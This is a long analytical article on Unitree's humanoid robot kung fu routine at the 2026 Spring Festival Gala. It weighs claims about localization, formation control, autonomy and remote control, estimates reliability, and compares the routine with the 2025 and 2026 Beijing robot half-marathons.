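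Unitree says its system processes information about the surroundings "hundreds of times per second". That doesn't necessarily mean hundreds of complete lidar scans. Gao and colleagues' program updates its position estimate 1,000 times a second, but only ten of those updates come from the lidar, and the rest come from the legs and motion sensors.

### Correcting position during a move

A robot that detects it is 15 centimetres too far left can correct the error only if its policy can act on that information. An ordinary motion-tracking policy can't, because its reference motion moves along with the robot. Cheng reports Wang as saying that intense movements made each robot drift slightly, so the team developed positioning technology to bring the robots back. According to Unitree's press release, the company's fine-tuned general control models could correct the robots' positions during martial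 arts moves.

Such a policy can spread the correction over several steps. If the robot takes six steps before the next flip, it only has to place each one 2.5 centimetres further to the right, which the audience is unlikely to notice. The robot can correct any error from a flip only in the steps that follow.

Cao and colleagues trained a policy that receives the robot's position, rewarding it for keeping the robot in the right place. The real G1 took extra steps to correct its position, 50 percent more than the reference motion called for with lidar and 30 percent more with motion capture. In a simulated test with perfect position data, the policy completed 53 percent of the highly dynamic clips, compared with 85 percent for the team's policy without position data, and it failed most of the clips with high kicks.

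The researchers suspect they just trained it less, so the result doesn't prove that good kicks and accurate positioning conflict. But it does show that adding a position signal to a capable policy isn't enough. If Unitree's policies could kick and flip while holding formation, as the company says, that is more impressive than the lidar.

### Cluster control

Even if every robot has an accurate position, the group still needs a plan. Unitree's cluster control system starts with a central station that, according to Tao, sends each robot its path and its sequence of moves. The robots carry them out and monitor themselves, and a robot that deviates can rejoin the formation. (A robot following an assigned path is autonomous only in a narrow sense.)

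Live Science reports that the system automated the process from AI-assisted choreography planning to coordination on stage. A separate pretrained model for fast movement let the robots follow their target positions while running with a fairly human gait. So one model probably handled much of the running, while others handled the acrobatics.

The paths need to specify times as well as places. Two robots can safely use the same spot if they pass through it at sufficiently different times, so they need a shared clock. If the station had to send a "go" signal for every move, a delayed radio message would make a robot late, whereas a robot that already has the schedule only needs to check the time. Unitree hasn't explained how its robots did this, but it claims they were synchronized to the millisecond.

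That claim is plausible for the clocks. A robot moving at four metres per second covers four millimetres in a millisecond, so clock errors of that size hardly matter. But the claim can't apply in the same way to the robots' movements, because they visibly landed at different times in the opening backflip.

The team matched the robots to the music and the children less precisely. CGTN describes the team's timing adjustments of a tenth of a second as "an accuracy of 0.1 seconds", but the size of an adjustment isn't a measured error. A kick moved by a tenth of a second in the schedule can still come early or late in the performance. The children had no clock to follow, so they presumably learned the robots' timing in rehearsal, along with the music.

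### A tenth of a second at a run

Suppose one robot starts a formation change 0.1 seconds late:

position error = speed × time error

A robot running a tenth of a second late at Unitree's top speed of four metres per second is 40 centimetres behind its place, nearly its own width. At the assumed 0.5 metres per second for the 2025 walk, it would be five centimetres behind, and few viewers would notice. If all the robots are late by the same amount, the formation keeps its shape but falls behind the music.

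The danger is greatest where paths cross. If two robots running at four metres per second are due at the same point a quarter of a second apart, the second should be one metre away when the first passes. If the first is 0.1 seconds late and the second 0.1 seconds early, the gap shrinks to 20 centimetres and they collide. At a walking speed of 0.5 metres per second, robots one metre apart are due two seconds apart, so the same errors reduce the gap only to 90 centimetres.

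A collision at a run is also more serious than one at a walk. A 35-kilogram G1 running at four metres per second has 280 joules of kinetic energy, more than it releases when it topples from standing, while an H1 walking at 0.5 metres per second has about six. If both robots can slow down by four metres per second every second, the G1 needs one second and two metres to stop, and the H1 needs about three centimetres. The G1 also needs two metres to accelerate at that rate, so the robots could only have reached full speed on runs of more than four metres.

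The change from a slow walk in 2025 to a run in 2026 is therefore evidence of progress in coordination, even though the H1s could already move faster than they did in the 2025 show.

### The figures Unitree hasn't published

Unitree has given a maximum speed, the types of sensor and a general description of the software, but not how far the robots were from their marks, either on average or at worst. It said in its release that the system "solved the problem of cumulative motion errors", and the formations looked orderly on television, but a camera at an angle can hide an error of ten or twenty centimetres. The nearest published comparison for a lidar-guided G1 is the 12-centimetre error that Cao and colleagues reported for slower movements.

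*GLoRI* (2026) fitted the G1 with a tracker that works with base stations placed around the room, because the robot had no built-in localization suitable for the paper's controller.

Another gap concerns delay, because Unitree's phrase "ultra-low latency" describes the communication between robots, not the age of the position data that each policy receives. If a position is 50 milliseconds old, a robot running at four metres per second has since moved 20 centimetres. Software can allow for a steady delay by predicting ahead, but a varying delay is harder to correct. *Physical AI* (2026) describes substantial delays on the G1, which one team traced to lidar data and messages about the robot's state sharing the same software channel. The team reduced the delays by sending fewer lidar points and using shared memory.

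Collisions are the least documented part of these runs. Careful planning can keep the paths apart as long as every performer is on time. Unitree hasn't explained whether a robot could brake or swerve by itself if another fell in its path or a child stood in the wrong place, or whether the central station could stop the group. It hasn't published how many collisions occurred in rehearsal.

### Later displays with more robots

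On 23 February 2026, a week after the gala, Unitree released a 40-second video of G1s performing punches, kicks and flips in front of the Hall of Prayer for Good Harvests at Beijing's Temple of Heaven. Tao counts 49 robots, as does The Week's *Humanoid robots stage martial arts show in Beijing* (2026), which relies on the same Global Times report. eHangzhou's *A futuristic spectacle* (2026) and VnExpress both give 50. A Unitree representative said the robots used the gala's cluster control platform. Staff described the routine as pre-programmed, without remote manual control, and said a robot could rebalance itself after a bad landing.

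The video shows that the platform could direct about twice as many robots. It is weaker evidence about localization, because the robots mostly moved in unison, which tests the shared clock more than the ability to run along crossing paths. A film crew can also put robots back on their marks between shots.

Gadget Review's *Humanoid Robots Perform Perfectly Synchronized Lunar New Year Performance in China* describes another post-gala video, in which more than 40 robots arranged themselves into New Year greetings. That is a better test of whether each robot can reach its assigned place, though a written character is still readable if a robot is 20 centimetres out.

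## How much the robots sensed and decided for themselves

Unitree called *WuBOT* "fully autonomous", but the phrase can mean that a robot balances without help, finds its own place on the stage, performs a script without anyone steering it, reacts to a partner, or chooses what to do next. Success at one of these is little evidence that a robot can do the others.

In its press release, Unitree credits better localization and control with letting the 2026 robots change formation quickly and accurately, and presents the autonomous performance as the result. It doesn't claim that the robots chose their moves. In its prospectus, Unitree also describes the 2025 dance as a fully AI-driven automatic group performance. By the company's own account, then, both shows were automatic, and the new feature in 2026 was the speed of the formation changes.

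In the table below, "shown" means the broadcast itself is good evidence, and "claimed" means we mostly have to rely on Unitree or press reports.

| Ability | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing without help | Shown | Shown |
| Finding its place on the stage | Claimed | Claimed, and the fast formation changes support it |
| Following the script without live steering | Claimed | Claimed, and very likely for the flips and runs |
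| Reacting to a partner | Claimed for the music, not shown | Claimed for the weapons, not shown for the children |
| Choosing what to do | Not shown | Not shown |

Balance is the clearest example of something the robots controlled themselves. Nothing held them up in either show, and no operator could have kept them upright from a distance, because a person takes about 0.2 seconds to respond to something they see. In that time, a policy running at 50 commands a second sends ten to every joint.

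### The "cerebellum" and the "brain"

Chinese robot makers often call motion control a robot's "cerebellum", after the part of the human brain that coordinates movement. They call understanding, decision-making and planning its "brain". Both gala acts relied mainly on the cerebellum. Unitree says in its prospectus that its early research focused on the cerebellum and the robot's body, and that it gradually put more work into the brain from 2024.

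The company has since released two models for the brain. One, from September 2025, predicts how the robot's surroundings will change as it acts. The other, from January 2026, turns images and verbal instructions into movements. Both came out before the kung fu show, but no published account connects them with it. On the night of the gala, Wang told Cheng that the robots' brain wasn't yet general-purpose enough for ordinary homes.

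Many people in the industry use a scale from L1 to L5, which He Xiaopeng, the head of the carmaker Xpeng, adapted from self-driving cars. *扔掉遥控器* (2026), an article about remote controls from the Chinese business site Huxiu, describes the levels. At L1, an operator controls every movement. Between L2 and L3, the operator assigns tasks and the robot carries them out. Between L3 and L4, the robot can do a task alone after a person demonstrates it once. At L5, a request such as "bring the water over" is enough. The article puts most of today's humanoids at the beginning of L2.

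A choreographed show fits this scale badly. The staff gave the robots all their instructions beforehand, so the robots need none during the act, which makes them look advanced.

### Handkerchiefs and staffs

In Zhao's article on the 2025 dance, Unitree's marketing representative says that each robot's arm ended in two motors. One kept the handkerchief spinning at high speed, and the other threw it out and retracted it. This suggests that the handkerchief stayed attached to the arm the whole time, so the robots did not catch it in the ordinary sense.

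A device like this needs no camera. Spinning pulls the cloth outwards and keeps it flat, so it behaves much like a solid disc. At three turns a second, the outward pull on a point 20 centimetres from the centre is about seven times as strong as gravity. The motors only have to turn at the right speed and pull the cloth back at the right time. An ordinary motor controller could do both, although the representative said the device also used "multiple AI control algorithms".

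In 2026 the robots held their props in new hands, which Unitree says could switch quickly between weapons and grip them firmly. Holding a prop this way is harder, because a weapon pulls on the hand that holds it. If a robot grips a half-kilogram staff 25 centimetres from its middle and holds it level, the wrist must supply about 1.2 newton-metres of torque, and more when the staff swings. A Unitree technician said the hard part was sensing the weapon's state and outside disturbances in real time, and adapting to them.

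A policy can detect a staff slipping in the robot's hand without using vision, because the slip changes the load on the wrist and elbow, which changes the joint readings.

According to Geopolitechs, the robots also caught sticks during the sparring. If a stick flew into an open hand at two metres per second and the hand had six centimetres of room to spare, the fingers would have 0.03 seconds to close. A robot that closed its hand at a scheduled moment would usually miss, so it would have to see the stick coming or feel it touch the palm. But if a child placed the stick in the robot's hand, a schedule would be enough. Unitree hasn't explained how the catches worked. Replacing the handkerchief device with working hands made the robots better at holding objects, but it isn't good evidence that they could see the objects.

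### The planned fall

The drunken boxer's fall looked real enough that Cheng asked Wang in an interview whether it was an accident. Wang said it was part of the storyline and that the programme needed some humour. Chi Yuhan, the director, also said the team had scripted it. According to Geopolitechs, Chi added that the idea came from footage of a robot falling in rehearsal.

A robot can get up from a planned fall more easily than from an accidental one, because the team knows how it will land and can prepare a reference motion that starts from that pose. After an accident, the robot may be lying on its own arm or against a table. The software then has to detect the fall, work out the robot's position and find a way to get up from there. Unitree's "Anti-Gravity" video from September 2025 suggests that the G1 could already do some of this, but the gala didn't test it.

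### Who adapted to whom in the sparring

Reuters' *China's Spring Festival Gala features humanoid robots* describes the robots waving swords, poles and nunchucks close to the children. If a pole's tip is 1.2 metres from the robot's shoulder and the arm swings at four radians per second, the tip moves almost half a metre in a tenth of a second, so someone had to make sure that the poles and the children were never in the same place at the same time.

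The engineers adjusted the timing of the robots' individual moves to suit the children before the show. During the performance, the children probably did nearly all the adapting. A child can wait to block a blow that comes slightly late, for example. The robots had lidar, which can detect a child, but Unitree mentions it only for keeping the robots in position.

The best evidence that the gala robots were not watching their opponents and choosing their blows is an announcement Wang made on 5 November 2026. *Unitree founder explains why robot fighting is less entertaining than before* (Global Times, 2026) reports him saying that two robots had fought each other fully autonomously, with a single model processing what they saw and choosing their actions in real time. Wang said Unitree had completed this in the past one or two months, which was more than six months after the gala. He would hardly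 have presented it as new if the robots had already been doing it in February.

Even the new system had only a dozen to about twenty actions, though Wang said it could "in theory" combine hundreds or thousands after training. If it works as he described, it is a much bigger step towards reacting to a partner than anything in *WuBOT*.

(When two staffs hit each other, the robot does have to respond, but only to the knock. A policy that has learned to withstand random pushes makes the same kind of correction whether it hits a child's staff or a door frame.)

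People's Daily made a similar claim about the 2025 dance. Yang wrote there that the H1s could sense their surroundings in every direction, "understand" the music and adjust to its rhythm in real time. The broadcast can't confirm this, because a robot following a preset schedule would look the same if the music went as planned. A proper test would be to have a band speed up without warning. The claim is also harder to believe because the team spent so much time preparing for 2026 by matching the robots' moves to the music by hand.

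### The remote-control allegation

People operated some of the robots by remote control, according to Frank Tian Xie, who teaches business at the University of South Carolina Aiken. He made the allegation in an Epoch Times article (Zhuang, 2026, *China's AI Robot Spectacle Masks Harsh Commercial Realities, Experts Say*). The article doesn't explain what he based the allegation on or which of the four companies' robots he meant.

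Zhuang also mentions online footage in which a backstage operator with a controller shadowed each robot, but gives no date or place for it. The mention comes right after a description of accidents at 2025 races, so the footage may not be from the gala. The outlet belongs to Epoch Media Group, which strongly opposes the Chinese government. Geopolitechs also writes that the gala robots were "possibly" under remote control, again without evidence.

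Even genuine footage of controllers backstage wouldn't settle how much the robots decided for themselves. Huxiu explains that operators of humanoids mostly use the controller to send high-level commands, such as moving forward, switching modes or going to a target, while the robot works out its own steps and balance. Robots that race autonomously still need an operator to start them. It would also be sensible to have someone ready to stop two dozen robots swinging weapons near children.

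Live steering is implausible for most of *WuBOT*. A backflip takes little more than half a second, so an operator could react perhaps twice. A robot running at four metres per second travels 80 centimetres before an operator can respond, so 24 people with joysticks could hardly have kept the robots on crossing paths. Live steering was more feasible in 2025, when the robots walked at an assumed half a metre per second and would have moved only ten centimetres in the same time. An operator could also have steered the H2 in the slow closing scene of 2026. But Unitree says the formation changes were automatic in both years, and nobody has produced evidence to the contrary.

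### Stieler's argument

The most useful criticism of the show, which applies whether or not the robots were remotely controlled, comes from Georg Stieler, head of robotics and automation at the consulting firm Stieler Technology and Marketing. The Irish Times' *China’s robots can dance. What else can they do?* quotes him as saying that such routines involve "very little environmental perception". In his view, they combine imitation learning with a controller that keeps the robot balanced. The robots had practised the routine hundreds or thousands of times, and nobody could simply tell them to change direction or do something completely different. Stieler thought the show had little bearing on whether robots could work reliably in unstructured surroundings, as factory robots must. He added that dexterity was improving more slowly than locomotion.

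His description of the method fits the published research on motion tracking well, but he probably overstates his point about changing direction. Wang told Cheng that the robots could run along arbitrary paths, so engineers could presumably have given them a different one. People would still have had to choose the new path, and a completely new kind of move would have needed more training.

Stieler is mostly right about perception, even though the robots had lidar. They used it to compare the fixed surfaces around them with a map, and a robot can do that without recognising a child or a table. The robots also performed in a place that the companies had studied closely. Zhuang cites a Beijing Daily report that one company built a full-size copy of the gala stage in an empty factory. It marked the floor in one-metre squares so that a robot's backflip would land in the right one. Liu (2026),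 in *Has China already secured its ticket to the era of widespread robotics?*, also argues that an engineering gap remains because the stage is a controlled environment. (Geopolitechs also counts a "high-friction" floor among the stage's advantages, but the glass was in fact slippery.)

Another robot at the 2026 gala shows what Stieler found missing. Galbot's robot rolled walnuts around in its palm, picked up broken glass and folded clothes. Wang He, the company's founder, told Global Times that these weren't preset routines and that the robot made its decisions in real time. It could hardly have repeated a fixed movement, because glass breaks differently each time and a shirt never lies in quite the same folds. But the robot appeared in a short film, with the walnuts in only one or two shots, so viewers couldn't tell how often it had failed. *WuBOT* was a better test of reliability because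 it was live, though Galbot's tasks required much more perception.

### Wang's reply and two analysts

When people ask why robots should perform at all, Wang answers that they have to stand steadily and move reliably before they can work. According to Geopolitechs, he told the state broadcaster that performing, running and martial arts all improve that stability.

This is true of a robot that works on two legs, which is no use if it falls over while carrying a box. But a robot with good balance still has to work out which box to pick up, and many jobs don't need legs. Unitree writes in its prospectus that a human-like upper body on wheels is steadier when standing still, runs longer on a battery and costs less. It expects such robots to be practical sooner in some jobs, including logistics and reception work. So Wang is right that stable movement comes first for the robots his company mainly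 sells, but other useful robots can be developed without learning kung fu first.

Two analysts were more enthusiastic than Stieler in comments to the American business channel CNBC, reported in *China's humanoid robots leap from stumbles to kung fu flips* (Ngo, 2026). Reyk Knuhtsen of the research firm SemiAnalysis said people should take the robots seriously because they were becoming "visibly more lean, fluid, and capable". He expected them to reach human-level and eventually superhuman performance. His forecast has held up well for athletics, since Unitree's "Superman" robot made its two-metre standing jump only six months after the show. Knuhtsen also said the next phase would depend on better reasoning, longer tasks and the ability to combine actions into real chores. *WuBOT* combined dozens of actions, but people had chosen their order.

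Lian Jye Su, chief analyst at the research firm Omdia, saw the flips and weapon handling as signs of improved dexterity, which he thought suggested strong potential for physically demanding work with delicate tools. The gala is weak evidence for this, because a flip requires almost no skill with the hands and the robots had trained with models of the weapons they used on stage. Swinging a familiar staff is much easier than fitting a screwdriver into a screw, where an error of a few millimetres means failure. Su also cautioned that humanoids still had to prove reliable around people before they could do housework or help in healthcare.

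Robotics researcher Liu Shaoshan told Global Times that repeated tuning can raise a performance's success rate. He thinks whether robots become useful will depend on their hands, because most human work requires hands.

### Two to ten years

Wang doesn't claim his robots are close to general ability. He told Cheng on the night of the gala that a robot can work well when Unitree programs it for a particular environment, but that the company can't write a separate program for every home. According to TechNode, he said early in 2026 that large-scale commercial use was three to five years away, and ten at most.

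In July he described the turning point more exactly, telling Campbell (2026), in *The Robots Cometh*, that a robot would have to carry out 80 percent of spoken requests in a largely unfamiliar environment. He thought this could take two to ten years. In Huxiu's slightly different version, the robot completes about 80 percent of its tasks in 80 percent of unfamiliar places, which would be only 64 percent overall if it failed completely in the others. Either version is far beyond what the robots did in *WuBOT*, where they took no requests and performed in a thoroughly familiar place.

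Wang repeated the forecast on 20 August at the World Robot Conference in Beijing, the day after Unitree's shares began trading. He also said the company's robots were still less efficient than human workers and that Unitree had to retrain them for every new task. Their movements could still go wrong in "the last few centimeters or millimeters". Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *CEO of viral backflipping robot company*, notes that Wang had been more optimistic at the same conference a year earlier, when he expected the breakthrough within five years.

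Wang's longest estimate therefore doubled in the year his robots went from yangko dancing to wall flips. His caution is more convincing because he had good reason to sound optimistic that week. It also suggests that, at least in his judgment, progress in acrobatics hadn't brought general ability much closer.

### Who buys the robots

According to eWeek's *Humanoid Robots Go Public*, research and education brought in 73.6 percent of Unitree's humanoid revenue. Hernández Dalas (2026), in *Unitree IPO shows a real hardware business*, says that figure covers the first nine months of 2025 and adds that another 17.4 percent came from commercial uses such as demonstrations. The remaining 9 percent came from everything else, including industry.

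Global Times' *Unitree Robotics kicks off STAR market IPO pricing* (2026) puts humanoid revenue for 2025 at 868 million yuan, just over half of Unitree's total. The average price fell from 593,400 yuan in 2023 to 167,600 in 2025, according to eWeek. But laboratories that buy a G1 often want to write their own software for it, so strong sales to them are good evidence that the body is capable and affordable, but little evidence of what the robot can decide by itself.

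### Factory work in 2026

Unitree has promoted its humanoids for car factories since 2024, but its prospectus describes the company's own factory work up to mid-2025 as relatively small trials. In February 2025, Yang wrote that the electric carmaker NIO had already deployed the H1 to move materials, which makes the work sound further along than it was. A year later, Wang told Cheng that mass deployment in factories hadn't happened because robots still couldn't outperform people in many cases.

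Other companies have gone further. Campbell reports that Figure, an American company, sent its newest humanoid to a BMW plant in South Carolina in June 2026, after an earlier model had helped to build 30,000 cars there. In China, according to The World of Chinese, the start-up Robot Era had placed hundreds of robots in logistics centres by late May, and they were reportedly 90 percent as efficient as human sorters. The same month, Figure livestreamed a humanoid that processed nearly 250,000 parcels in 200 hours, about one every three seconds. Sorting parcels involves less spectacular movements than a wall flip, but the robot has to respond to whatever parcel comes next.

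A factory also needs a very high success rate. A robot that handled a part every 30 seconds and succeeded 96 percent of the time would fail about five times an hour. Someone would have to stay nearby to help unless the robot could correct its own mistakes.

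## The stumbles of 2025 and tests outside the theatre since

Less than three months after the yangko dance, Chinese humanoids were mocked internationally when clips from a Beijing road race on 19 April 2025 showed robots falling over, smoking and breaking apart. When the kung fu routine aired ten months later, Ngo contrasted it with both the race and the dance, under a headline about robots going from stumbles to kung fu flips in one year. To judge this comparison, we need to know whose robots fell, who was steering them, and how often robots stayed upright outside the widely shared clips.

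### The half-marathon of April 2025

According to TechNode's *Beijing hosts world's first half marathon for humanoid robots* (2025), the robots ran 21 kilometres on a track beside 12,000 human runners, over nine-degree slopes, gravel and grass. Fortune's *China's first robot marathon runners trip, emit smoke, fall apart* (2025), a Bloomberg report, says four of the 21 robots finished within the four-hour limit. ZME Science counts six finishers out of 21, and Xinhua's *Humanoid robot surpasses human half-marathon world record in Beijing* (2026) counts six out of 20. The higher counts probably include two robots that finished after the limit.

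The winner, Tiangong Ultra, took 2 hours, 40 minutes and 42 seconds, an average of 2.2 metres per second. X-Humanoid, a government-backed institute in Beijing, had built it specially for the race. The robot fell once and needed three batteries. It followed a man who ran ahead with a signalling device on his lower back, and CBS 58's *Chinese robots ran against humans in the world's first humanoid half-marathon* mentions a helper who kept his hands close behind it in case it fell. People running alongside steered most of the other robots with joysticks, and some had their robots on leashes.

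A robot called Huanhuan shook its head uncontrollably, crept forward and then collapsed, scattering its armour over the track. Shennong, a large machine with propellers, spun in circles, hit a wall and pulled its operators down with it. Another robot's head fell off. Smoke came out of the head of Little Giant, a 75-centimetre robot built by students, but it was so slow that its team had only planned to run the first three miles. Many entrants weren't designed to run fast enough to finish in time, according to Fortune, so the robots that didn't finish include some that never fell.

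Heat was a major problem. The heat in a motor's windings grows roughly with the square of the torque it produces, and it can build up for hours in a race but only for minutes in a gala act. ZME Science describes operators spraying coolant and reattaching limbs with duct tape. It quotes Alan Fern, a robotics professor at Oregon State University, who called the longer distance "a hardware robustness problem".

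The distance also makes rare mistakes matter. If a robot covers 85 centimetres with each step, the course takes about 25,000 steps. A robot that falls on average once every 25,000 steps has only a 37 percent chance of finishing without a fall. To have a 95 percent chance, it must average no more than one fall in nearly half a million steps.

A gala routine and a half-marathon test different abilities. Shang Yangxing, head of the robot maker BridgeDP, said the race tested stability but not whole-body coordination or manipulation, according to Caixin Global's *Beijing's Half-Marathon Robots Prove to be Also-Rans. But They'll Be Back* (2025). A robot could finish the race without being able to kick, and might overheat after a few kilometres even if it could flip.

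### Who was running the robots

Popular Science's *2025 proved humanoid robots are here to stay. And fall down* (2025) collected the year's best-known mishaps. The table combines that list with reports from the race.

| Incident in 2025 | Maker | Operator | Software | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February: H1 lunges towards a festival crowd | Unitree | Unitree, according to Popular Science | Presumably Unitree's | Probably tripped on a barrier |
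| April: G1 falls at the start of the half-marathon | Unitree | A customer's team | Not Unitree's, according to Unitree | "Mishandling", according to Unitree |
| April: Tiangong Ultra falls during the race | X-Humanoid | The maker's team, with a human guide | Presumably the maker's | Not reported |
| April: Huanhuan and Shennong drop out | Not reported | Their teams | Not reported | Collapse; loss of control |
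| May: G1s fall in a boxing contest | Unitree | Engineers with remote controls | Presumably Unitree's | A missed kick; a trip over the opponent |
| August: falls at the robot games in Beijing | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| November: AIdol falls on a stage in Moscow | AIDOL | Presumably the maker | Presumably the maker's | Calibration and lighting, according to the organizers |
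| December: Optimus falls backwards in Miami | Tesla | Possibly a remote operator | Presumably Tesla's | Not reported |

The G1's fall at the starting line is the incident most relevant to *WuBOT*, because the kung fu robots were G1s too. The clip spread widely, and Unitree responded that the company had not entered the race. TechNode quotes the company as saying that third-party teams had operated the robot, "which fell at the start due to mishandling". In Fortune's slightly different account, Unitree said a client had used the robot without the company's algorithms.

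If the customer had replaced the policy, the fall shows little about Unitree's software, but if an operator gave a wrong command, it suggests that a buyer could make a G1 fall quite easily. Unitree had an obvious interest in blaming the customer in either case, and no independent account of the fall establishes which explanation is correct.

Unitree's claim that it had no team in the race is easier to check. The Beijing government's *Race to Start This Weekend!* (2026) calls the following year's half-marathon the debut of the company's team, and China Daily (2026) also says the H1 was taking part for the first time. Unitree explained in 2025 that such an event needs months of preparation and that it was busy with a robot fighting show.

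Robots also fell at that show, in May 2025, and Unitree couldn't attribute those falls to a customer. Engineers steered four G1s by remote control. One robot, Silk Artisan, missed a side kick and dropped into the splits. Its opponent, AI Strategist, stepped over it, waved its arms and then tripped over it. Boxing is a harsher test than dancing because the robots have to knock each other down, but missing a kick and tripping over an obstacle are failures of balance and perception.

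The H1 at the February festival in Guangdong province apparently had a similar problem. Some viewers thought it had attacked an elderly spectator. Popular Science considers it far more likely that the robot failed to recognise part of the barrier, tripped, and flailed as it tried to recover.

About 500 robots competed at the first World Humanoid Robot Games in August 2025, in events including football, running and kickboxing. One runner retired after its head came loose, and a robot modelling a hat on a catwalk waved to the crowd and fell on its face. Popular Science judged the games a failure. But an H1 ran the 1,500 metres there in 6 minutes and 34.40 seconds, a competition record (Mullick, 2026, *Humanoid robot crashes after Beijing sprint*).

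### Whether the same machines went from stumbles to kung fu

Of the models that reporters named at the half-marathon, only Unitree's G1 went on to perform in the kung fu routine, *WuBOT*, with different software, a different team and modified hardware. Tiangong Ultra, Huanhuan, Shennong and Little Giant had no connection to Unitree. Noetix's N2 robot came second in the race, and the company's robots appeared at the 2026 gala in a comedy sketch, but not in the kung fu routine.

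A year of progress also can't explain the difference between the fall at the race and the flips, because the flips came first. Unitree had shown an H1 doing a backflip thirteen months before the race and a G1 doing a side flip one month before it. In the spring of 2025, Unitree's engineers could get a G1 to land a side flip, while a customer's G1 fell over at a starting line. The difference came from the software, the preparation, the operators, and which attempts the public got to see.

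The phrase is more accurate as a rough description of how Chinese humanoids looked to the public. Even then, it compares one company's rehearsed routine with a field that included student projects.

### Which moments people see

People share clips of robots failing badly, so the number of clips depends on how many robots take part as well as on how reliable they are. If one robot in a hundred has a spectacular fall, there would be about five such clips with 500 robots and about twenty with 2,000. To keep the number at five with 2,000 robots, the rate of falls would have to drop to one in 400.

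A company, by contrast, picks videos that show its robots succeeding. If a robot lands a trick one time in five, ten attempts give an 89 percent chance of at least one good take.

The live gala allowed no second take, but Unitree could choose the moves and had about three months to drop or adjust any that were unreliable. The routine therefore shows what the robots did best after that preparation, whereas the race clips show the weakest entrants at their worst. A company whose robots didn't improve at all could still produce both kinds of footage in the same year.

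### How much one clean show proves

Apart from the drunken boxer's scripted fall, published accounts of *WuBOT* mention no falls among the 24 G1s. Suppose there were none, and that each robot's chance of getting through was independent of the others'. The chance that all of them succeed is then

chance of a clean show = (success rate per robot)²⁴

| Success rate per robot | Chance that all 24 get through |
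|---|---|
| 88.3% | 5% |
| 91% | 10% |
| 95% | 29% |
| 99% | 79% |
| 99.8% | 95% |

As the top row shows, one clean show can only rule out failure rates above about 12 percent per robot, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. At 12 percent, the show would still go perfectly one time in twenty.

For all 24 robots to get through a show without a failure 95 percent of the time, each robot would need to succeed about 99.8 percent of the time. Researchers measured a 91 percent success rate for single moves on a real G1. At that rate, about two of the 24 robots would fail on average, and only about one show in ten would have no failures.

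Individual moves have to be even more reliable, because each robot does more than one. If every robot had ten difficult moves, the show would contain 240, and a 95 percent chance of completing them all would require each move to fail no more than about once in 4,700 attempts. Not every robot did every trick, but even a few hard moves per robot would require a success rate well above 99.8 percent for each move.

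The robots' chances of failing were not fully independent. They shared a floor, a control system and probably most of their software, so a slippery patch of glass or a wrong setting could bring down several at once. In the extreme case, they would all succeed or all fail together. The show would then count as one trial instead of 24, and a single success can't rule out even a 95 percent failure rate. A 95 percent chance of a clean show would also require only a 95 percent success rate per robot, less than if failures were independent. The real situation was somewhere between this extreme and full independence.

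Unitree probably knows the true failure rate from its rehearsals. If failures were independent, it would need about 63 clean run-throughs in a row to show with 95 percent confidence that each robot fails less than 0.2 percent of the time. The company hasn't published a count.

The same calculation for the yangko, in which none of the 16 robots fell, allows a failure rate of up to 17 percent per robot, so the lack of falls doesn't distinguish 2025 from 2026. The evidence of progress is that the 2026 robots completed much harder moves.

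### The same race a year later

The Beijing half-marathon, held again on 19 April 2026, is a better test of progress than the two galas because the distance stayed the same and the failures happened in public. TechRepublic's *China's Robot Half Marathon Was More Than a Stunt* (2026) argues that a 21-kilometre outdoor race exposes problems that a polished demonstration can hide.

| | April 2025 | April 2026 |
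|---|---|---|
| Teams | About 20 | 102 |
| Finished | 6 | 47 |
| Time limit | 4 h | 3 h 40 min |
| Winning robot | Tiangong Ultra (X-Humanoid) | Lightning (Honor) |
| Winning time | 2:40:42 | 50:26 |
| Average speed | 2.2 m/s | 7.0 m/s |
| How the winner found its way | Followed a human guide | Autonomous navigation |

The winner was more than three times as fast as the previous year's and beat the human world record of 57:20 by nearly seven minutes. Honor, a smartphone company, had equipped its robot with legs about 95 centimetres long and a liquid-cooling system, according to PBS NewsHour's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, defeating the human world record* (2026). The increase from 2.2 to 7.0 metres per second therefore measures progress in the best available robot, not in one company's machine.

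The organizers now had separate categories for remote control and autonomous navigation, and multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2. Another Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48:19, but it was remote-controlled. Its adjusted time was 57:59, so the title went to the autonomous one. According to TechRepublic, all the robots in the 2025 race were remote-controlled.

*Humanoid robot wins half marathon* (Tao, Chen and Niu, 2026) reports that 18 autonomous teams and 29 remote-controlled ones finished. About 40 percent of the teams had chosen autonomous navigation, which would be around 41 teams. That puts the finishing rate at about 44 percent for autonomous teams and 48 percent for remote-controlled ones, a surprisingly small gap. However, teams could choose their category, and the stronger ones may have chosen autonomy.

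The overall finishing rate rose from about 29 to 46 percent, but there were so few entrants in 2025 that the difference could be chance. The 2026 field also had more than 300 robots for 102 teams, so some teams may have used substitutes, as the 2025 rules allowed. The evidence that the robots became faster is much stronger than the evidence that they became more reliable.

More than half the teams still failed to finish. PBS NewsHour reported that one robot fell flat at the start and another ran into a barrier, and Xinhua photographed a Tiangong robot falling. But Tao and colleagues saw nearly all the entrants start steadily and adjust their speed smoothly on the bends, whereas many had struggled to balance at the start the year before.

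### Unitree's own runners

Three days before the 2026 race, Unitree's H1, the model that danced the yangko, ran a winding 1.9-kilometre qualifying course by itself in 4 minutes and 13 seconds, according to eHangzhou's *Unitree's humanoid robot breaks human 1,500-meter world record* (2026). That is 7.5 metres per second, nearly twice the 3.8 that an H1 averaged over 1,500 metres at the August 2025 games.

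The company bases its claim to have beaten the human 1,500-metre record on scaling that time to the shorter distance, which gives about 3:20 against a record of 3:26. The scaling is reasonable, because the same pace is harder to hold over a longer course with bends. But the run was a qualifier for a robot race and produced no official 1,500-metre time.

These H1s also differed somewhat from the robots in the dance. China Daily reports that the one in a sprint video weighed 62 kilograms, compared with 47 in the catalogue, and that Unitree had removed its head and hands to make it faster. In that form it reached a peak speed of 10 metres per second. The sprint therefore tested the legs and their controller, but not the dance's handkerchief work, which required hands.

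Honor took the first three places in the full half-marathon. Xinhua's photographs show H1s from two teams in the autonomous category crossing the finish line. Their pace over 1.9 kilometres would have been fast enough to win if they had kept it up for 21, but a long race also depends on cooling, batteries and avoiding falls.

In August, shortly before the second robot games, an H1 sprinting round an indoor track in Beijing veered off near the finish, hit some equipment and broke at the waist. Mullick doesn't identify the operator or the cause. If the robot weighed 62 kilograms and was running at the qualifying pace of 7.5 metres per second, it had about 1,740 joules of kinetic energy, roughly four times the energy a standard H1 releases when it falls over from standing. A fast robot can therefore do much more damage to itself and to anyone in its way, even if it falls less often.

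### The 2026 robot games

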